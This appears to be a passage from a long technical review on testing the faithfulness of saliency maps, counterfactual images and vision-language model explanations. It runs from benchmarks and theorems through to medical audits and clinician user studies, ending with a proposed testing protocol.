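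Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), takes this into account. It blanks the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image, trains five networks from scratch on each damaged dataset and measures their accuracy. Blanking the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than blanking pixels at random. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random. Two methods did much better. Both add noise to the image 15 times and combine the resulting maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. The whole study trained 2,700 networks on 540 damaged datasets, which is beyond the budget of most companies seeking approval for a product.

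Plain gradients thus pass the randomisation test and fail ROAR. The two results are compatible because ROAR never tests the network that the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

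The difference matters for shortcuts. Suppose a map correctly shows that the classifier relies on the hospital mark in the archive where every pneumonia film has both an opacity and a mark. When the engineer blanks the mark on every film and retrains, the new network learns to use the opacity. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map gets no credit under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues reply that repeating the test at several levels of removal reveals such redundancy, since accuracy collapses once both features are gone. But it collapses at the same level whichever feature the map ranked first, so the engineer still doesn't know which one her classifier used.

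*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, have a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture. A network can often reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours after they are removed, so a scattered map may score badly even if every pixel it highlights mattered.

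### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only an attribution map can predict how the model would respond to a change in the image. One of their examples is whether a model uses the watermark on an X-ray. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have.

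*Completeness* means that the attributions Φ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this image and its average output over a baseline, such as a blank image or the training data:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

*Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

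These properties guarantee little, as an example with a single feature shows. The feature is the brightness of a hospital mark, which is 0.5 on this film and 0 in the baseline. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score with no mark | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
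| A: flat near this film | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: steep near this film | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C: steep near this film, but high without a mark | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, although making the mark slightly fainter lowers B's score and leaves A's unchanged. Model C's attribution is zero, so an auditor might conclude that the mark has no effect, although a small change to the mark affects C's score exactly as it affects B's.

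The theorem makes this general under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour,

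$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the rule's worst-case probability of correctly identifying a model that reacts to the mark. Specificity is its worst-case probability of correctly identifying a model that ignores the mark. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee more than 0.5 for both.

The theorem describes a worst case over all possible models, and training might never produce the models on which these methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, with ten trained networks per dataset and 20 test examples for each. On images, SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and LIME, none of which the theorem covers. However, the experiments treated single pixels as features, while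 a doctor wants to know about larger objects such as drains. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still highlight the right part of the X-ray.

The theorem also has exceptions. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly shows whether a model reacts to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the feature altered.

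### Plant a shortcut

An engineer can test an explanation method on a network built with a known fault, because the correct explanation is then known. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They trained networks on these images after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class only.

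The researchers then tested whether each network had learned to rely on the shortcut. They took images without the tag that the network did not assign to the tagged class, added the tag, and measured the percentage that switched to that class. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three signals.

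With both kinds of network, researchers could test whether a method marks the tag when the network uses it and the tag is in the picture, whether its explanations of ordinary pictures differ between the faulty network and the normal one, and whether it attributes the decision to the tag when the network ignores it.

Saliency maps and concept tests could reveal visible shortcuts (the tag and the stripes) when the auditor knew what to look for, but they did worse on the blur. When she didn't know what to look for and had only ordinary pictures, none of the methods conclusively revealed the fault. Saliency maps also marked the tag even when the network didn't use it.

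Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations and a control group saw only predictions. No type of explanation helped people detect that the classifier relied on a shortcut unless they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even with a warning, the study found evidence that only the concept test helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

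*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some post hoc explanations may detect it effectively. This is a useful correction, but a score can detect differences between two sets of explanations that may be too small for an auditor to notice, particularly if she has no fault-free network to compare with.

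Neither paper tested counterfactual images, which may have an advantage here. A search that is free to edit anything might remove a tag that nobody had suspected of influencing the decision. But it can reveal that influence only if the tag is already in the picture or the generator can add one.

The developer's criterion on the runway requirement sheet was to identify at least 19 of 20 planted shortcuts. These results suggest three additions to it. Some of the shortcuts should be faint, like the blur. The auditors shouldn't know what the engineers have planted. And the set should include networks without a shortcut, because an auditor who accuses every network finds all 20. Even then the sample is small. A method that finds only 80% of shortcuts still has a 7% chance of finding 19 or more out of 20:

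$$0.8^{20} + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{19} \approx 0.07$$

The test also concerns networks the engineers built for it. Real shortcuts may be harder to see than a tag, and success on the test networks doesn't prove that any particular explanation of the product is right.

### Change one factor at a time

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a network used the tag by adding it and checking whether the network's answer changed, rather than by relying on an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues obtained their correct answers in a similar way, by making 20 copies of each example that differed in one feature. An engineer who suspects that a network uses a particular feature can run the same kind of test on the network she intends to use, without retraining it.

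A counterfactual image shows which features may have affected the decision, but it often changes several at once. A tester can separate their effects by undoing one change at a time. In the earlier example, where the score was opacity + 4 × mark − 2.5, the generator faded both the opacity and the mark to half. The mark is in a corner, so the tester can restore it alone by pasting the original corner back.

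| Film | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 |
| Generator's edit, both features at half | 0 |
| Edit with the original opacity restored | 0.5 |
| Edit with the original mark restored | 2.0 |

Restoring the mark reverses four-fifths of the drop in the score, so the picture that misled the radiologist is now evidence that the model uses the mark as a shortcut. She should also make a control edit, such as erasing a patch of the same size and contrast elsewhere, because the seams left by pasting might themselves change the score.

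This works well for objects in separate areas of the picture. It is harder for features that overlap and for lighting or blur, which affect the whole picture. She should still test features in pairs when either alone is enough to keep the label, as with the collapsed lung and its drain.

### Scoring the software that makes the images

Testing each picture by hand is slow, so a team choosing between methods needs scores for whole batches. Bender and colleagues start from criteria that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explaining expert systems, and turn three of them into measurements:

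- *Fidelity.* The edit should follow the main ways in which the classifier's answer varies. They measure how many flips also work on a second network (the non-adversarial rate), and how often the edits change the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions (the dominant rate).
- *Understandability.* The edit should change few things. If it changes three attributes by 10, 1 and 1, the average of the smaller changes is a tenth of the largest, and the sparsity score is 0.9.
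- *Sufficiency.* The explanation should give enough information to act on, which they measure by how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ.

They add a practical measure called gain. A simulated user, who knows the true features, looks at the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. The researchers retrain the classifier and test it on images without the planted shortcut. If its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, it makes half as many errors, so the gain is 50%.

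The table gives results for three methods, including the paper's own, SCE. In the "square" task, the classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of a square but had learned to use the background. In the "smile" task, images with one of the labels had a copyright tag. In the tissue task, all the malignant samples came from one hospital. The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth, which is the share of all attempts that flipped both networks.

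| Task | Method | Labels flipped | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both, of all attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41% | – |
| | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 59% | – |
| | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89% | – |
| Smile with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% | 3.0% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% | 69.6% |
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 3% | 0.0% |
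| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9% | 9.3% |
| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96% | 93.4% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16% | 7.0% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41% | −3.8% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53% | 22.0% |

DiME ranked first by label flips, changing 93% of the tissue labels, but the classifier performed slightly worse after the corrections. DiME's dominant rate on that task was 2.1%, so its edits nearly always changed something other than the feature that mattered most.

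The other scores can mislead too, because Bender and colleagues calculate them only for successful flips. ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate on the squares but flipped only 3.4% of the labels. A team should therefore always report the flip rate beside the non-adversarial rate.

SCE's large lead may come partly from the choice of measure. SCE searches for its edits on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate tests edits on another imitation. Gain is better evidence, because the simulated user can't correct a shortcut that isn't visible in the pictures. But measuring gain requires someone who already knows the shortcut, so it only works on test networks.

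### Must an edit work on a second network?

Bender and colleagues measure the non-adversarial rate by training a copy of the classifier, starting from different random weights, to imitate the original's outputs. If 1,000 edits flip the original's decision and 640 of them also flip the copy's, the rate is 0.64, about what DiME scored for blond hair. They treat a higher rate as a sign of greater faithfulness because they expect an adversarial pattern to depend on the original's exact weights and so fail on the copy.

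But an edit can fail this test and still describe the original network correctly. For example, one of the 360 failed edits might remove a reflection from the runway that the network on the aircraft relies on, because of a quirk of its weights, but the copy does not.

Some of the 360 will have failed only because the search stopped too close to the decision boundary. If the search stops as soon as the target class has a probability of 0.55, the logit is only 0.2 past the boundary, so a copy whose score differs by slightly more than that in the wrong direction will keep its old label. At a probability of 0.85 the margin is 1.7. The same method can therefore raise its rate by pushing each edit further, without revealing anything more about the classifier.

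An edit can also pass the test and still mislead. The generator that fades the opacity and the mark together would score close to 1.0, because its edits flip the decisions of both the faulty classifier and the sound one.

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that they want stable features. The manufacturer will retrain the network for the next version, and a correction for a feature that both networks use is likely to remain useful. A faint pattern that affects one network and never occurs naturally in a camera's images probably won't cause an accident unless an attacker puts it there. If a team has time to investigate only some of the 1,000 edits, it should begin with the 640.

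That justifies ranking the edits, but it does not justify calling the other 360 unfaithful. The rate measures how well an edit transfers to another network, so "transfer rate" would be a clearer name. ROAR has the same weakness because it also judges an explanation of one network by how other networks behave.

For a network already in service, repeating the edit on other images is more useful. If removing the reflection makes the same network miss the runway in 150 of 200 other frames, its dependence on the reflection is stable across images, even if no copy of the network shares it. If the edit has this effect in only one frame, the engineer has probably found noise.

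### Try every relevant target class

A method's scores also depend on which label change the researchers ask for. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five methods in *Does Target Class Matter?*, using nine network designs, six for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They tried to turn each of 100 images into every other class.

| Method | Digits: all attempts that succeeded | Digits: images with at least one success | Photographs: all attempts that succeeded | Photographs: images with at least one success |
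|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| Alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

Alibi-Proto-CF failed in a third of all attempts, but a developer who may choose the target class can still report that it explains every image. Success rates vary greatly between pairs of classes. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, and a 7 into a 6 in 9%. An investigator needs an explanation for a particular target class, so an easy change to another class doesn't help her.

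Kareem and colleagues trace the failures to time limits, settings that restrict the search too much, and bugs in the published code. When they excluded the attempts that ran out of time, PIECE's success rate for turning a 4 into a 9 rose to 78%.

They also compared several scores for how plausible the pictures were, and found little agreement. On the digits, the correlation between a score based on autoencoders and one based on similarity to real images was 0.01. Their own proposal, Moran's I, measures how alike neighbouring pixels are, and its correlation with the similarity score was 0.26. It can detect checkerboard patterns, but a smooth picture isn't necessarily realistic. If plausibility scores disagree this much, none of them can replace a measure of faithfulness, which the study didn't include.

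The comparison between methods is flawed because some ran in one software framework and some in another, so the researchers had to train two versions of most network designs. On the photographs, the versions differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. Comparisons between target classes within one method don't have this problem.

### Consistency, sufficiency and the number of images

An explanation such as "threshold markings found" also has implications for other images. If the markings were enough to produce the answer for this image, they should be enough for others. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) express this as two probabilities. Let *e*(*x*) be the explanation for image *x*, and let *x′* be a second image drawn at random from those the system receives in practice.

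$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ is true of } x'\big)$$

A consistency test compares images that received the same explanation. A sufficiency test covers every image that the explanation fits, whatever explanation that image received. If the software explains one detection by the markings, every frame with markings should produce a detection. Bender and colleagues use "sufficiency" in a different sense.

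The number of images needed depends on how many different explanations the method can give. For *K* explanations and a mean squared error of at most ε, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this many images are enough:

$$n \geq K \cdot \frac{12}{\varepsilon} \log \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

The pilot's display has three fixed messages. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives about 20,500 images. This guarantee is cautious because it allows for very rare messages. If the three messages are equally common, another bound in the same paper gives about 400. With 50 possible explanations, the first formula gives about 342,000. In one of the paper's experiments, the explanations came from a decision tree with 2,048 leaves and were perfectly faithful by construction, yet the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9.

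The estimate of faithfulness fails if no explanation occurs twice. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that look identical on any finite sample, although one is perfectly faithful and the other scores 0.5. This is a serious problem for counterfactual images, because every edited picture is different. A team can get round it by grouping the edits under names such as "drain removed" and "lung re-expanded", but it is then testing the names people chose rather than the pictures themselves.

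Another suggestion is to read a counterfactual as a claim that the original label holds for every image closer to the original than the edited one. For X-rays, this leaves almost nothing to check, because hardly any real film is that close to another.

High scores don't establish what caused the decision either. In the pneumonia archive, the explanation "opacity present" is true of exactly the films the classifier labels "pneumonia", so it has perfect consistency and sufficiency, even though the classifier relies mostly on the mark. At a hospital that doesn't use the mark, a film with an opacity scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the classifier calls it normal, so sufficiency collapses. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a team should check faithfulness again on the population where it will use the system. When they split one dataset into two groups with different compositions, the most consistent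 method differed between the groups.

### Test a written reason by editing what it cites

A vision-language model's stated reason is easier to test than a heat map in one respect, because it names its feature. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, who work at Mercedes-Benz's research arm in North America, automated the test in four steps:

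1. Ask the model a question about a picture, and then ask for the reason behind its answer.
2. Have a language model extract the visual features that the reason cites.
3. Have an image editor change one cited feature and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Ask the original question again, and have a language model judge the new answer and the new reason.

The judge gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and one if the new reason reflects it. The final score is the product of the two, so a feature counts only if it earns both points. For example, if a model's answer is that cars may go because the light is green, and it gives the same answer and reason after the editor turns the light red, it scores zero.

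On 120 picture-and-question pairs, the five models' average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even the best model failed about a third of the time. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B, which then both extracted the features and judged the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555, about what two of the other models had scored under the original judge. Replacing the image editor instead lowered the score only to 0.657. Another reason not to rely on the ranking is that the original judge came from the same family as the winning model.

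The judging prompt contains the edit instruction but not the edited picture, so if the editor fails to carry out the instruction, a model that correctly repeats its old answer loses the point. Some edits also make more than one change. One sample instruction turns a firefighter into a woman and replaces the hose with a cello, so a new answer wouldn't show which change caused it.

A failed test doesn't prove that the first reason was false, since the model may have had two sufficient reasons and mentioned only one. For a chest X-ray, a better test would edit the cited feature and a likely alternative separately. If the model says "collapsed lung" and cites the edge of the lung, an engineer can re-expand the lung in one copy of the image, erase the chest drain in another, and record the model's probability for each, if available. If erasing the drain makes more difference, the stated reason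 left out the more important feature.

### A short protocol

The numbers below are examples, and a real team would base its own on the harm that a false explanation could do. Steps 2 and 3 test the explanation method, and steps 4 to 6 test the explanations it has produced for the network in use. Step 4 applies to written reasons as well as to pictures.

| Step | What the team does | Pass criterion |
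|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict | Writes down, before any test, which feature the explanation names, which edit will test it and how the score should move | An outsider could tell from the scores alone that the prediction had failed |
| 2. Randomise | Explains 100 images again for a network with random weights and for one trained on shuffled labels | The explanations name the same feature as before no more often than chance would produce |
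| 3. Plant | Gives auditors 20 networks with shortcuts, some of them faint, and 20 without, in random order | The auditors identify at least 19 shortcuts and accuse at most one clean network |
| 4. Change one factor | Edits the named feature in 300 new images, and makes a control edit of the same size in each | In at least 285 images, the score moves as predicted and further than under the control edit |
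| 5. Count everything | Records every attempt for each target class that matters to safety, with the reason for each failure | No relevant class is missing, and every reported rate includes the failures |
| 6. Try a second network | Applies the successful edits to a retrained copy | None: the team investigates edits that transfer first, and repeats the others on new images before dismissing them |

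If a method passes steps 2 and 3 but one of its explanations fails step 4, the team should reject that explanation but may keep the method. If explanations keep failing step 4, the planted shortcuts were probably too easy, and the team should go back to step 3 with harder ones.

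## What audits and user studies found in medicine and driving

Since 2020, researchers have applied parts of this protocol to medical classifiers and found real faults. Studies of clinicians and patients who saw explanations while making a diagnosis have had much less encouraging results. The pictures were often similar in both kinds of work, and the main difference was whether anybody tested an explanation before acting on it.

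### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

In the first year of the pandemic, many groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether such networks had learned to recognise the disease. They had good reason to doubt it, because developers had often taken all their films of infected patients from one source and the other films from elsewhere. Hospitals differ in their machines, the lettering on their films and how they position patients, and any of these differences could separate the two groups as well as the disease did. The pneumonia archive described earlier, in which a hospital mark appeared on every film with an opacity, has the same fault in a simpler form.

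The researchers first tested the networks on X-rays from new sources, and accuracy fell. The drop suggested that the networks used shortcuts but didn't show which ones. To find them, the researchers combined saliency maps, generative methods that transform one kind of X-ray into another, and editing by hand, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the picture. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where the researchers worked, lists text markers and patient positioning among the features the networks used instead of signs of disease.

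The hand edits matter most because they leave the lungs unchanged. If a researcher moves a text marker from one chest X-ray to another and the model's score changes, this suggests that the marker caused the change, provided that a control edit has no such effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a network at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. If two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a network that detects the patient's position will appear to recognise the disease at both. A certifier who asks only for good results on data from another hospital could approve such a network.

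They conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before a hospital adopts a model. Their evidence supports requiring follow-up experiments as well. An explanation alone could have made matters worse, because someone who had seen only the maps that highlighted the lungs would have been reassured.

The networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

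### Dermatologists describe the edits

DeGrave and Lee later worked with the Stanford dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou on an audit of five classifiers that judge pictures of skin. This is the strongest practical case so far for counterfactual images. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the five included classifiers used in academic research and others sold to consumers. Their task was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from lesions that resemble it. The audit had four stages:

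1. For each classifier, a generative model redrew pictures of lesions so that the classifier rated one version as more likely to be melanoma and another as less likely.
2. Dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.
3. The researchers counted how often each difference recurred across many pictures.
4. They compared the resulting list with the features that dermatologists use themselves.

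The University of Washington's *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024) reports that the classifiers used many features that dermatologists trust, such as patterns of pigment within the lesion. The classifiers also responded to medically irrelevant features, including the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance of the picture, which depends on the camera and the lighting.

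A concept test would have required a researcher to suspect colour balance and name it beforehand. Here the generator produced the change and a doctor noticed it. The doctors' expertise was useful because a dermatologist recognises a particular pattern of pigment where an engineer might see only a darker brown patch. It mattered just as much that the researchers asked the doctors what had changed between two pictures, rather than whether the pictures made a convincing case for the diagnosis. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes the purpose as finding out where the models use clinically significant features and where they "miss the mark".

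Daneshjou's claim to Stanford HAI that "we can now see what's going on under the hood" is a little too strong, because the generator might darken the lesion and warm the light together, and the doctors would then record both changes. To separate their effects, an engineer can use ordinary photo software to adjust only the colour balance of 500 real photographs and measure how much each classifier's score changes.

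Skin texture is harder to edit cleanly. An auditor can instead reweight a set of real pictures so that the suspected feature is equally common in both classes. Suppose that she has 100 melanomas, 80 of them on rough skin, and 100 harmless lesions, 20 of them on rough skin. A classifier that looks only at the skin gets 160 of the 200 right, which is 80%. She then gives each of the 80 melanomas on rough skin a weight of 0.625 and each of the other 20 a weight of 2.5, so that each group counts as 50, and does the reverse for the harmless lesions. The classifier's weighted accuracy falls to

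$$\frac{50 + 50}{200} = 50\%$$

A classifier that ignores the skin and is equally accurate on rough and smooth skin would keep its accuracy. Reweighting can't separate two features that always occur together, because there are no pictures of one without the other to weight more heavily.

When Stanford HAI described this audit, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any image-based computer vision model for dermatology. By August 2026, MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* referred to several FDA-approved interfaces that help clinicians identify skin conditions. The findings about the five older classifiers don't automatically apply to these interfaces, but the same four stages would apply.

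### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Researchers can also evaluate explanations by comparing them with an expert's. In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) had radiologists outline ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. They compared these outlines with maps from seven saliency methods and, as a human benchmark, with other radiologists' outlines. One measure divides the overlap between the map and the outline by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 400 pixels, the map marks 600 and they share 200, the score is 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25.

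GradCAM generally did best, but all seven saliency-map methods scored significantly below the human benchmark. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Hospitals should therefore not rely on these maps to locate nodules.

The study is less useful for judging whether the maps describe the network because, as Jin and colleagues argued, agreement with a radiologist measures plausibility. GradCAM's maps are also coarse, because the network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid of large cells. Even a correct map of a small nodule will therefore extend beyond the radiologist's outline.

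### Biased advice with a heat map

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The idea that they do has influenced policy. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has called for developers to make their models' logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

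The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The first two cases came without AI advice. The next six came with a model's ratings of the possible causes, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

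| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, no heat map | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heat map | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each judgement was effectively a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50%. Without heat maps, the biased advice therefore removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing. The Hospitalist reports that they mainly lost specificity, meaning they diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would have remained about four points below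 their unaided accuracy.

The heat maps pointed to the real fault but still failed to protect the people who saw them. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, in bones outside the lungs where no doctor would look for pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the explanations obvious and expected participants to notice.

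Part of the problem may be that a map highlighting the bones shows which part of the image the network used, but not what information it took from that part. A clinician would have to work out that bone density indicates age and that the model was using age as a stand-in for pneumonia. Each clinician saw at most three such cases, mixed with three sound ones. A developer who looked at the same kind of map for a hundred patients would see highlighted bones repeatedly.

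The study was an online survey with no real patients, its participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have understood the maps better. But clinicians on a busy ward have less time than people answering a survey, so it would be rash to assume they would do better.

### Explanations that persuade

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), a study in Radiology, compared two types of explanation. It gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Some physicians saw local explanations, which marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with typical examples of the disease.

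| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with local explanations | With global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

A marked area clearly helped the physicians when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either type of explanation. The physicians also accepted advice with a marked area more quickly, whether or not it was correct. The assistant was simulated, so the study measured how physicians respond to explanations, not whether the explanations accurately described how any network made its decisions. Still, the physicians' situation was close to that of a physician who receives a plausible explanation and can't check it.

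*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes a larger project that extends the comparison to patients. Its experiments included 623 lay people, who judged whether pictures of moles showed cancer, and 153 primary care physicians, who listed possible diagnoses for various skin conditions. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar pictures, a heat map or an explanation written by a large language model.

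HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every type of explanation made the lay people more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations raised their confidence even when the prediction was wrong, and people often found vague, generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. This is worrying for written explanations, because vague reasons are the hardest to test. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when shown only the prediction.

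Xu commented that "how we present a recommendation matters as much as whether it's correct". That may be right for the physicians, but for lay people who defer to whatever the software recommends, the prediction's accuracy must matter more than its presentation.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed lesions 2.8 percentage points more accurately with a system that gave its reasons in their own professional terms than with one that gave none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, reports a less favourable result from Jin and colleagues' analysis of ratings by 35 neurosurgeons. Alone, the neurosurgeons graded 82.5% of the tumours correctly. This rose to 87.7% with the classifier's prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the further gain was not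 statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) were judged to be at low risk of bias, so the average published result deserves some scepticism.

### Hypotheses and reasons

These studies are easier to understand if we consider what the viewer could do next. Suppose a heat map for "pneumonia" highlights the collarbones. An auditor can treat this as a hypothesis that the network is using the bones. She can test it by looking at a hundred more maps, editing the bones in some of the films and comparing patients of different ages. If the hypothesis is wrong, she has lost an afternoon's work. A clinician who sees the same map has one patient and no access to the network, so he must treat the map as a reason to accept or reject the diagnosis. If he chooses wrongly, he may give the patient the wrong treatment.

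An explanation method can be accurate enough for an audit but far too unreliable for a diagnosis. If only three out of ten counterfactual images point to a feature that the network really uses, an auditor who tests all ten still ends up with three confirmed faults, which makes the method useful. But a clinician who accepts all ten as reasons for the network's decisions is misled seven times.

Marked areas have a third use, which explains some of the benefits in the user studies. A radiologist can also take a marked area on a film as a sign that the patient has an abnormality there, and check by looking. If the software marks a nodule she overlooked, she sees the nodule, and it doesn't matter to her patient whether the network relied on it. This would explain why physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study did better with marked areas when the advice was correct. But the check depends on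 the viewer's own skill, so it helps least when the evidence is faint or the viewer has no training. It also can't show whether the network will be right next time.

HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the AI when they were shown explanations before forming their own view. The researchers suggest requiring users to commit to an initial hypothesis before they see the explanation. A doctor who has already written "heart failure" can compare that with the model's answer, and a disagreement prompts her to look again. This makes her less likely to accept the explanation without thinking, though it doesn't test the explanation itself.

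None of these studies randomly assigned the same explanations to auditors and clinicians, so the difference between the two uses could partly come from the auditors' extra time, access to the network or knowledge of machine learning. Researchers are also more likely to publish an audit that finds a fault than one that finds nothing, and nobody knows how many shortcuts the published audits missed. The tests with planted shortcuts suggest that auditors miss many when they don't know what to look for. Still, auditors need time and access to test hypotheses, so a comparison that removed those advantages would also remove much of the auditing process.

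### The edits people would make

Few of these user studies involved counterfactual images, although developers of such images often claim that people find them natural. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations had tested anything on users. Most of the image studies were small. In a test of the 2019 method that swaps regions between pictures, 26 people classified birds with 77.8% accuracy when they saw counterfactual regions and 71.1% when they saw no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

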